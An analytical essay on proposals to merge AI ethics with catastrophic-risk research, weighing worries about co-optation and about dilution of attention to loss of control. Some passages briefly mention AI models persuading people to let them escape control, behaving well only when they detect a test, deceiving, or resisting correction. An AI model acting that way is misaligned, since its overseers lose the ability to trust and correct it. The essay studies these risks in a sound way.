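# Co-optation and dilution: two worries about joining AI ethics with catastrophic-risk research

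## The two research communities and the proposal to join them

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research both study the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI ethics covers the harms AI does to people and institutions now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and asks who is responsible for them. Catastrophic-risk research, often called "AI safety", covers harms on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Some researchers propose to join the two as "sociotechnical AI safety", which would use technical and social methods to study and reduce both present and future AI risks. Some ethics scholars fear that this would lead to co-optation, in which AI developers adopt the vocabulary of ethics but keep their own priorities. Some catastrophic-risk researchers fear dilution, in which a broad agenda draws attention away from loss of control,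 where AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them.

### Two fields

AI ethics developed around systems already in use. One of its best-known questions is whether COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, wrongly flags Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it did, and researchers have argued ever since about what a fair error rate would be. Much of the field's work appears at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) dates them to 2014 and 2018 respectively. The field's funding comes from universities, public science agencies, charitable foundations and sometimes technology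 companies.

Catastrophic-risk research started from machines that did not yet exist. A typical question is what happens, and how bad it can get, when a powerful optimiser pursues a goal that leaves out something people care about. Some of the answers appear at computer science conferences. Many appear on the Alignment Forum, a website that stands in for a journal and admits only contributors its moderators judge to be experts, according to Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Much of the research comes from staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the rest from nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which are funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

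People used to separate the fields by time horizon, calling one near-term and the other long-term. That never worked very well, and it works worse now that many catastrophic-risk researchers worry about the next five to ten years. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for a bridge between the two camps. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the two labels combine several separate disagreements, including how certain and how extreme a harm is.

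### From coal mines to AI policy

A sociotechnical explanation treats a technology and the people, organisations and power around it as one system. The idea came from research in British coal mines. In 1949 the mines were newly nationalised and short of workers, absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and new machinery was not raising output as much as it should have. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were looking for ways to raise productivity without much new capital. One of their trainees, a former miner named Ken Bamforth, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found something odd in a new seam, the Haighmoor.

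Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, gives a first-hand account of the Haighmoor miners, who worked in small groups that swapped jobs and shifts and largely supervised themselves. They were seldom absent, had few accidents and dug a lot of coal. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had broken the work into one-man tasks under coercive supervisors. Trist concluded that the machinery did not require this arrangement, although everyone had assumed it did. In 1950 he proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system", whose results depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other. A later comparison in Durham gave the idea firmer support. On two coal faces that matched in conditions, equipment and personnel, the self-managing groups produced 25 per cent more, with half the accidents, sickness and absence.

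The regional coal board had stopped the Haighmoor research long before that. It feared that giving miners' groups autonomy would shift power, and it objected even to a mention of the seam in Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper. Retellings tend to omit this. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf describe a mine owner hiring the researchers to rescue an investment in machinery, and the lesson they draw is mostly about efficiency. Trist describes a dispute over who controls the work, which is much closer to the dispute ethics scholars have with AI companies.

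The term passed from the mines into management theory and software design. Scholars of science and technology later used it to explain, for example, why some early bicycle designs survived and others vanished, which depended a good deal on ideas about how women ought to travel. By 2023 it had reached AI policy. NIST, the American standards agency, called AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" in its framework for managing AI risk.

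In a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf complain that officials and companies often leave the word "sociotechnical" undefined, or use it to mean only that technology and society affect each other. They want it to refer to a method. Their example is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning system at Duke University Hospital that helps staff detect sepsis, which is deadly and hard to diagnose. The designers modelled physicians' diagnostic skill, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of running the system and interpreting its output. It succeeded partly because they rebuilt their routines around it, which no test of the model's accuracy would have shown.

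### Three versions of the proposal

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* in July 2023, is the best-known statement of the case. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They noted that AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Governments were following the companies' lead; Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, current or potential. They wanted to use one method to study the subject matter of both fields, and to give the people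 affected by AI more say.

A catastrophic-risk researcher can agree that institutions decide whether anyone uses a safety technique and still think the main problem is that the techniques do not exist yet. Such a researcher would see social analysis as a useful addition to technical work, but not as a reason to change the priorities of that work.

The joint framing soon reached politics. Chen (2023) recounts in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that on 1 November 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against the most vulnerable. On 16 and 17 November, Lazar and colleagues brought members of both fields together at Stanford for a workshop on sociotechnical AI safety.

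One talk there, by the MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, went further than a call for good will. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, an optimiser whose goal omits some of the features its user values will eventually produce results that are arbitrarily bad for that user. In a toy case, someone values hours of video watched, *w*, and hours of rest, *s*, where *w* + *s* = 24, and their wellbeing is log *w* + log *s*. Their wellbeing is highest with twelve hours of each. An app that maximises log *w* alone pushes *w* towards 24 and *s* towards zero. As *s* approaches zero, log *s* falls without limit, and so does the person's wellbeing.

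At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a case where *w* matters to one person and *s* to another. If the goal leaves out the second person, that person becomes steadily worse off, as well as being denied a share of the benefits. A standard argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously is therefore also an argument for the wider participation that ethics scholars ask for. Valenzuela and Harding note the obvious objection that the proof treats the features as independent, when real ones may not be. For example, a viewer who never rests will soon stop watching, so an optimiser that takes account of this has a reason to leave the viewer some rest.

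Another speaker, Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila research institute, recommended System Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who and what controls the system, and look for control actions that could lead to those losses. The technique seems well suited to hospital software, but it assumes that people have some control of the system and already know which losses they care about. In a loss-of-control scenario, the first assumption is in doubt. Marie-Therese Png, of Oxford, pointed to the cheap labour that AI developers draw from poorer countries and argued that power shapes what counts as a risk. Staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented projects that collect public views on how models should behave.

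The workshop mainly put people in touch with each other. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who studies the AI safety community, suggested that ethics researchers could learn from how well that community organises itself. Lazar and others were already planning further events to build up a subfield, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*.

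The agenda by Curtis and colleagues is the most concrete of the three. Its fourteen authors drew on conversations held mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and they offer fifteen research proposals on governing AI, understanding it and improving its social effects. Several of these proposals serve both fields. A model that persuades people well can spread misinformation, and it may also persuade people to let it escape their control, so one evaluation of persuasion informs both concerns. Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to look for reliance on race or sex, or for signs of goals that nobody intended. Better protection for whistleblowers would cover both an engineer who reports a biased product and one who reports a deceptive, highly capable system.

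The proposal is lopsided, though, because Curtis and colleagues set out to extend existing AI safety work with the knowledge and concerns of AI ethics, rather than combine the two fields on equal terms. They left out proposals that involved no new research, such as founding public institutions or changing how companies are structured. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it excludes many of the measures that would shift power, and shifting power is what many ethics scholars care about most. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their perspectives centre on safety, risk mitigation and harms from existing systems, and that the work needs people who know social justice, legal theory and international governance. They also warn against "democracy washing", and say that public deliberation must have real power over decisions about AI.

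### What "merging" can mean

People who argue about merging the fields may mean different things by it. In the modest version, the fields share problems. Two groups might both measure persuasion and compare results, but otherwise stay separate. A shared community goes further, with common conferences, employers and funders, or a single government office. A shared worldview would mean agreement on which harms matter most, how likely catastrophe is and who should decide.

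None of the three proposals depends on a shared worldview, which would be hard to achieve. In a talk at Stanford, Ahmed described a safety community with close ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Many ethics scholars start from history and power instead. Some advocates of cooperation would rather keep such disagreements visible, an approach called "critical bridging".

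The two worries apply to different kinds of merging. Dilution is a minor concern when the fields share a single evaluation, because each gets a result it wanted anyway. It becomes serious when one office with one budget has to cover everything. Co-optation requires contact between communities, because a developer must first borrow a community's language or hire its people. A merging of worldviews could raise one worry without the other. If a developer sincerely came to share the priorities of AI ethics, that would not be co-optation, but a catastrophic-risk researcher would have more reason than before to fear dilution.

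### What each worry predicts

Co-optation means taking over another group's language or people without changing one's own priorities, methods or commitments. The coal board did not co-opt the Haighmoor miners, because it wanted neither their practice nor any discussion of it. If AI developers are co-opting ethics, we would expect them to use words like "sociotechnical" and "participation" in more of their documents and to hire ethics researchers, without changing their budgets, their release dates or who has the right to say no. Technical safety papers would borrow the terms but seldom cite or use the scholarship behind them. Companies would break their promises once keeping them cost money. Evidence against co-optation would include a company delaying a product because of an ethics finding, or a public panel whose decisions bind the company.

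Dilution is the loss of attention, money, precision or political support for one problem when people group it with many others. Each kind of loss should leave its own trace:

- **Attention:** people who have just read about discrimination by AI should report less concern about catastrophe.
- **Money:** funds and staff for work on loss of control should shrink after a merger.
- **Precision:** "safe" should come to cover so many properties that an official finding of safety no longer tells a reader whether anyone tested for loss of control.
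- **Political support:** measures against catastrophic risk should lose votes because of the other causes attached to them.

Research on loss of control can receive a smaller share of a budget but more money. Suppose one programme spends its entire £10 million budget on this research, and a broader successor spends £12 million of its £50 million on it. The share drops from 100 to 24 per cent, although funding rises by £2 million. To show that a merger diluted funding, a critic needs evidence that research on loss of control would have received more money without the merger.

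The word "sociotechnical" should become more common if developers are co-opting ethics, if the broad agenda is crowding out research on loss of control, or if the proposal is working. Counting how often it appears will therefore reveal little about which of these is happening.

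## The worry that developers will adopt ethics language for their own ends

Ethics scholars expect co-optation partly because they think technology companies have already co-opted the word "ethics". In the late 2010s these companies published ethical principles, appointed ethics boards and paid for ethics institutes. Critics accused them of "ethics washing", meaning that they used ethical language or activities to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing their conduct to match. Much of the criticism of "sociotechnical AI safety" is the same charge applied to that newer term.

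### Ethics washing

The phrase dates from at least May 2018, when Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, used it at a conference in Cambridge. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits him with it and is one of the first extended treatments of the idea. Ethical principles can set a higher standard than the law, but Wagner's complaint is that companies can also offer them as a substitute for it. He recalls a panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the company receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

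Wagner saw the same substitution in the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not simply enforce the Charter. Under voluntary guidelines, people would have only "potential fundamental rights". They could not go to court over a violation, and the Commission would probably legislate only after companies had broken the guidelines often and in public.

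The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write those guidelines, came away with a similar view. He sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group, which included 23 people from companies and only four ethics experts, according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. Their list included scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces and running AI systems that pose as something else. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and it does not appear in the final version of April 2019. Metzinger (2019) had already called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides for the European Parliament.

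He also objected to their title phrase, "trustworthy AI". In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI will do wrong more effectively. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world. His main charge was that companies cultivate ethical debate to gain time, and there was some evidence for it. In November 2018 the expert group had suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared finishing the ethics guidelines late.

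Industry was not responsible for every deletion. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, including systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that two ethics scholars, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave if the section stayed. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who studies catastrophic risk, had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, and he endorsed Metzinger's charge in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). So people on both sides of the present dispute objected to the same document.

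If companies hoped to prevent regulation altogether, they failed, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition. It is less clear whether the guidelines delayed the Act.

Some critics went on to treat "ethics" as little more than a name for corporate public relations. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, thinks this is a mistake because it reduces moral philosophy to the boards and checklists that companies have made of it. She sees moral philosophy as a way to evaluate policies, including self-regulation. Metzinger's red lines illustrate her point, since somebody has to explain why citizen scoring belongs on the list and credit scoring, for example, does not. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, gives a related warning that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values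 AI systems embody.

In *The contestation of tech ethics*, Ben Green criticised the ethics that technology companies practised as vague, toothless and too focused on individual engineers. He proposed a sociotechnical approach as the remedy, but companies could adopt the word "sociotechnical" too.

Scholars who fear that developers will adopt ethics language for their own ends describe four ways this could do harm. People can keep using a word but drop the demands that came with it. Companies can earn a reputation for virtue by taking part in ethics research. A shared label can narrow the range of remedies people propose. Developers can also give established terms new meanings.

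### Words that lose their demands

Under a sociotechnical analysis, developers are responsible for what their product does once it is in use in a hospital or a workplace. Chen and Metcalf point out that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have all described some of their work as sociotechnical. They suspect that some technologists use the word to mean the difficult social questions that engineers can leave to somebody else, which is nearly the opposite of its original meaning. If that usage spreads, a company can disclaim responsibility for a problem by calling it sociotechnical.

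Chen and Metcalf offer this as the cynical reading, qualify it with "arguably" and name no developers who have done it. They give firmer evidence in a footnote. In 2023 two committees of the European Parliament proposed that standards under the AI Act should take account of fundamental rights, the environment and "sociotechnical aspects" of AI systems. The proposal was dropped in negotiations, and the final text focuses on technical standards. So "sociotechnical" was left out where it would have created a legal duty. The footnote does not show whether companies were behind the change.

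A phrase can also lose its force without anyone intending it. In 2016 the US Congress required home-care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to log their visits in a tracking app. The law called for a "minimally burdensome" system, but federal officials gave little guidance on what that meant, and the states ended up with intrusive rules and badly designed apps that left many workers feeling watched.

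The main reply to the whole worry is that critics can hold a company to the language it adopts. Once a company describes its work as sociotechnical, they can ask what it has done to deserve the description. One of Chen and Metcalf's examples shows how this might work. OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya to help prepare training data for a filter meant to stop its GPT-3 model from producing toxic text. Chen and Metcalf argue that efforts like this have deepened technology firms' reliance on underpaid contract labour. A company that talks only about its model can treat those workers' pay as a matter for the contractor, but this is much harder if it has said that the people around the model are part of the system.

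Critics already use "safety" in this way. The advocacy groups Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology published a letter titled *Ensuring "AI Safety" Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (Data & Society, 2024). *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) gives policymakers questions to ask about any AI system, starting with what surrounds the technology.

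The reply depends on what exactly a company has promised. Wagner suggested six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- The company involves the people affected early and regularly.
- Independent outsiders oversee it.
- It explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the choice.
- It does not offer ethics as a substitute for human rights.
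- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

If a company met these conditions, it would be easy to tell when it broke its word. The reply works less well for vocabulary than for published commitments, because a company that merely calls its research "sociotechnical" has promised very little. Even when a promise is precise, someone must have the power to penalize the company for breaking it, and whether companies keep such promises can only be judged from their conduct.

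### Taking part as proof of virtue

The most detailed accusation of co-optation concerns FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that technology firms take part to certify their commitment to ethics. They examined one conference paper closely, looked up who funded and ran the conference, and drew on research into conflicts of interest in medicine.

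The paper was a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software tests job applicants and scores them by their similarity to an employer's successful staff. The auditors, led by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, found that Pymetrics met the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, which says that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50 per cent of men, for example, it should pass at least 40 per cent of women.

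The company had also paid Wilson's team, set the scope of the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors. One of them, its chief executive, was listed last, a place computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. When the conference accepted the paper, Wilson was on its executive committee. He and his colleagues disclosed the funding and the limits on their work, and said the company had not altered the audit's methods or results.

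Young and colleagues accept that the result might have been the same without the company's money. They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the result had been bad, and they object to how little it examined. Software can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still reject good applicants who don't resemble the current staff. They fear that the company will advertise an independent audit and that employers will then cite it to defend against discrimination claims.

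Young and colleagues cite a company blog post from May 2020 as evidence that Pymetrics exploited the paper's acceptance, but the paper appeared in 2021. The post can show that the company advertised an outside audit, but not that FAccT's approval helped it do so.

The medical comparison is stronger. Company-sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods are rigorous, because of choices about what to publish and how to interpret the results. Tobacco companies funded research into topics such as heredity and cancer, and cited it as evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. Industry money can therefore distort a field by influencing which questions researchers ask, even if it corrupts no individual study.

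Technology firms clearly had the opportunity for such influence at FAccT. The sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, alongside charitable foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee listed a technology firm as their affiliation, and nobody on the executive committee came from a civil rights or activist group. But one audit cannot show how often this opportunity led to bias. A test like the medical ones would compare the conclusions of industry-funded papers with those of independent ones.

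The conference has also published work its sponsors disliked, including a 2021 critique of large language models that Google had tried to suppress, and the accusation of capture itself. Young and colleagues anticipate this objection, drawing on a theory that criticism from inside an institution helps to legitimise it. If that theory is right, friendly and hostile papers both count as signs of capture, and it is hard to say what an independent conference would look like.

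In 2021 a group of members complained that FAccT did not make authors disclose their funding, and the conference responded in 2022 by introducing more detailed disclosures for individual papers. It could not easily refuse, because its name includes "accountability" and "transparency". Young and colleagues want further changes, including a registry of research funding across the field and far more places for activists, perhaps even a majority.

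### What a shared banner leaves out

Chen objects to "AI safety" because of what governments do with the phrase. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 promised "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The order combined protections in housing, work and education with technical rules for the most advanced models, and Chen concedes that this was smart politics. Politicians need a phrase that rival groups can share. Agencies then have to turn the phrase into tasks they know how to do, such as setting standards, collecting reports and ordering audits.

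Some demands are lost in that translation. An audit can establish whether a warehouse's scheduling software treats men and women alike, but it is a poor way to decide whether the employer should be tracking every worker's movements at all. Chen fears that people who set out to challenge surveillance and the decline of workers' power will end up enforcing paperwork requirements instead.

He supports this with an analogy from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless white mobs. According to Murakawa, condemning lawless violence made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. Reformers turned to modernising the police and making their procedures fair, and this later helped the prison system grow.

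In both cases, an objection to a practice becomes an objection to how carelessly somebody carries it out. But the analogy is a weak prediction about AI policy. In its 1947 report, Truman's civil rights committee listed four rights, with safety first and equality of opportunity among the others. The committee also called for an end to segregation, and Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate the following year. Evidently, reformers could use the language of safety and still make structural demands. America's prison population began its steep climb only in the 1970s, by which time crime, sentencing and party politics had all changed. Murakawa may be right that the earlier reforms made the later growth easier, but they were at most one cause of it.

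Police reform also made the police stronger, whereas an audit costs an AI company money. Chen could answer that audits give companies legitimacy, and that large companies can afford them more easily than small rivals.

Another gap in his argument is that it assumes structural measures would have done better without the shared label. The sociologists Law and McCall (2024) lend him some support. They contrast governing AI for safety with governing it for equity, and conclude that the safety approach dominates American policy and is inadequate. Ethics scholars could take this as a reason to avoid the label, or equally as a reason to work under it and broaden what it covers, since policymakers already use it.

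### Old safety terms with new meanings

Developers have borrowed language from safety engineering as well as from AI ethics. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the terms engineers use for nuclear plants and weapons and emptied them of meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

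The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found modern risk analysis, gave experts the job of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people and society the job of deciding how much of that risk to tolerate. Society's decision sets a risk threshold, a level above which somebody must act. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million. He thought it was a mark of an autocratic society for experts to do both jobs.

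Once a threshold is in place, engineers write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. The requirements can be very exact. On one common scale, a protective system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West compare engineering practice with what AI developers write. In engineering, the target comes from the public threshold, and the safety case shows whether the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reverses this order by referring to a robustness target based on a safety case. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case takes over a decision that belongs to society. Other proposals would have developers argue that a model will not "autonomously" undermine safety measures or cause a "catastrophe",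 without defining those words or giving a probability for either outcome.

The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas AI developers use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful. "Safety" has become mixed up with alignment, which is about whether a system does what people intend, even though a targeting system could do what its operators intend and still kill civilians.

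Khlaaf and Myers West warn that a defence official could read "safety case", assume that the usual standard applies, and approve a system with only a "veneer of safety". Their comparison of definitions is convincing. They present the mistaken approval as a possibility, and it depends on officials failing to notice that the definitions differ.

Catastrophic-risk researchers reasonably answer that nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to calculate a failure rate, so a figure such as one in 10,000 would be invented. But this does not justify using the engineers' term "safety case". Developers who cannot supply the evidence that a safety case normally contains could call their document something else, and a defence ministry would have good reason to hesitate before using the system.

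Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of existential risk, together with fear of an arms race with China, serves to speed up the military's adoption of AI. That may be true of some companies, but it poorly describes the many people who want development to slow down because they fear loss of control.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) extend the argument about language to whole debates. They contend that these debates can serve the industry as "decoys" that keep critics busy with the details of AI while investors and companies consolidate their control of chips, data centres and capital. They identify five such debates, about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, how it will disrupt work, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

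Vertesi and colleagues think that well-meaning critics create some decoys unintentionally. For instance, when a company invites a community to help improve a product, the community helps build it but gains no say over whether it should exist. This example is uncomfortable for sociotechnical AI safety, whose advocates want affected people to take part. Vertesi and colleagues also recall that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the American Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI developers. Such rules can protect established firms from newcomers. Altman later went along with President Trump's policy of removing barriers to AI, which suggests that a public request for regulation does little to bind a company when the government no longer wants to regulate.

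This essay is interpretive, and it would be easy to label any debate a decoy. But Vertesi and colleagues say what they would prefer, including stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on capital gains. They also see more promise in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant "gatekeeper" companies, than in its AI Act. They seem to judge a measure by whether it changes who controls the money and infrastructure.

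Most research on biased algorithms would fail that test, whether or not its authors had any contact with catastrophic-risk researchers. Tafani's *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives* makes a similarly sweeping criticism, dismissing both algorithmic fairness and the alignment of AI with human values as ethics washing. If these critics are right, AI ethics already has a serious problem, and keeping it separate from catastrophic-risk research will not solve it.

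### Companies and the catastrophic-risk community

AI companies and the catastrophic-risk community would co-opt ethics for different reasons, though critics often treat them as a single opponent. A company wants revenue and the freedom to act without outside constraints. A funder who fears human extinction may have no commercial interest, and may sincerely welcome ethics researchers while still ranking every problem by how much it affects the risk of catastrophe.

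Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the second kind of co-optation could work. They see AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads the community's papers in the evenings. This person belongs to both the company and the community, which helps explain why critics conflate the two.

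The community has been well funded. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable offshoot of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many organisations and projects that spread the community's ideas. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community carried on. A group with its own forums, funders and career paths can take in newcomers without changing much. An ethics researcher who wants one of its grants has an incentive to present discrimination, for example, as a step towards catastrophe.

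Ahmed and colleagues show that the community has the means to take over the language or people of AI ethics. They deliberately leave that field in the background, so their study cannot establish whether this has happened. The research agenda by Curtis and colleagues adds AI ethics to an existing safety programme, which is roughly the arrangement that critics fear.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities. Insularity alone is neglect rather than co-optation, because a community that ignores AI ethics takes nothing from it.

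Co-optation by companies and co-optation by funders also call for different responses. Ethics scholars will usually need a law, a contract or bad publicity to change a company's conduct, whereas a sincere funder might respond to an argument. If a funder began to pay for research on labour exploitation without asking how it related to extinction, that would be good evidence against co-optation.

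## The worry that a broad agenda will draw attention from loss of control

Many catastrophic-risk researchers also object to how language has changed. For years a small group used "AI safety" to mean preventing an AI catastrophe, and many of them think the phrase now covers too much to be useful to them. Someone can hold this view and still care about biased lending. They reason that loss of control could kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless, that nobody yet knows how to prevent it, and that there may be no second chance, whereas a country that fails to stop discrimination can pass a better law later. If this is right, even a modest loss of attention is very harmful, and a false impression that somebody is dealing with the problem may be worse than open neglect. People who share the worry expect language, incentives, institutions and party politics to draw attention away from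 loss of control.

### A name that no longer names the problem

David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute, blames his own community for the first broadening. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their subject respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that discusses accidents largely through an imaginary cleaning robot. An academic could study how to stop a robot from knocking over vases without defending any view about human extinction.

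Krueger thinks this partly succeeded, but the people it attracted did not always share the original concern. Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the British institute, described his own field as "AI safety" but did not accept the label "AI existential safety". Krueger's community had popularised the longer phrase to undo the dilution it had once found useful. Others switched to "alignment", by which they meant keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its creators or humanity. Some even pushed for "AINotKillEveryoneism", which a commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* praises for keeping the central issue in view. The meanings kept shifting anyway. A researcher recently told Krueger that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

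A vague name can mislead people who use it to decide where help is needed. A minister who hears that a company has doubled its safety team cannot tell whether anyone on it studies loss of control, and a donor may conclude that the field has enough money. Krueger himself does not think the confusion has done very serious damage.

Fearnley and Habli (2025) suggest in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that breadth also makes developers more precise, because as "safety" covers more harms, those who write safety cases will have to state which harms they mean and why they chose them. This seems plausible where a regulator reads the safety case and can send it back, but less likely where developers set their own terms, since some proposed safety cases already leave "catastrophe" undefined.

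### Easier problems in place of harder ones

A company that wants credit for safety has a reason to choose the kind of safety it can deliver. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels to help the environment and saved on laundry. An AI company might say "safety" when it means its model is unbiased and not hateful. It might also start a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob fears that people would then work for harmful companies by mistake, and that the companies would have less reason to do the difficult work.

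Reducing offensive outputs is a tempting substitute for work on loss of control because progress is easier to measure. Engineers can send a model ten thousand prompts, count the replies that contain slurs, make a change and count again. They have no comparable way to measure whether a much more capable model would accept correction. A manager who has to report progress on "safety" every quarter will probably prefer to work on offensive outputs.

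Work that draws attention from loss of control can also be superficial. *Public-Facing Censorship Is Safety Theater*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, points out that a filter can hide harmful output from users without changing the model. It warns that this could create an illusion of safety and let serious faults go unnoticed, because nobody would see the blocked output.

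A commenter on Vaintrob's post made the good objection that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The charge of safety-washing could therefore become a "bludgeon" against anyone who favoured a different approach. The commenter also thought that making AI harmless now was highly relevant to making it harmless later.

Vaintrob conceded the danger but replied that people work on sexist outputs for different reasons. One developer may treat them as practice for controlling more dangerous systems, while another thinks sexism is important. A third may find catastrophic risk too hard, know how to reduce sexism, and call that "safety". Only the third developer worried Vaintrob. The commenter described a researcher who had looked into extinction, found the arguments flimsy and chosen to work on harms from existing systems, such as faulty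 medical diagnosis. The commenter shared this position and thought it would be strange to tell such a person that their work is not about safety. The commenter welcomed Vaintrob's suggestion of "existential safety" as a name for the problem of extinction risk.

These motives are hard to check from outside, because all four people might publish the same paper. It is easier to ask them how the work would reduce catastrophic risk. The X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire for this purpose, which one of its creators recommended in the comments on Scholl (2022), *Safetywashing*, an earlier post on the same theme. A useful answer about a filter or a training method would cover whether it still works on a system that is trying to get around it.

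But keeping the fields apart would not remove the temptation. The first tactic on Vaintrob's list is to pick the most convenient safety paradigm, and a company could do that entirely within catastrophic-risk research.

### Different tools and different offices

The best-known public dispute over the term "AI safety" took place in the news outlet Semafor in March 2024. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quoted an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had been warning about AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

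Auditing a lending system and investigating loss of control do call for different work. An auditor can check a lending system by comparing thousands of past decisions across groups of applicants, and a court can compensate people the system treated unfairly. Investigators of loss of control have no past cases to compare. They need access to models before release, and they have to consider that a model may behave well only because it has detected the test. Someone trained for one of these jobs would not necessarily be good at the other.

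Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long focused on existential risk, gave Albergotti slightly different advice. He wanted people to name the specific risk they meant, such as deepfakes or the risks of open-source models. Under that approach, no group could reserve the word "safety" for its own concerns, including people who worry about extinction.

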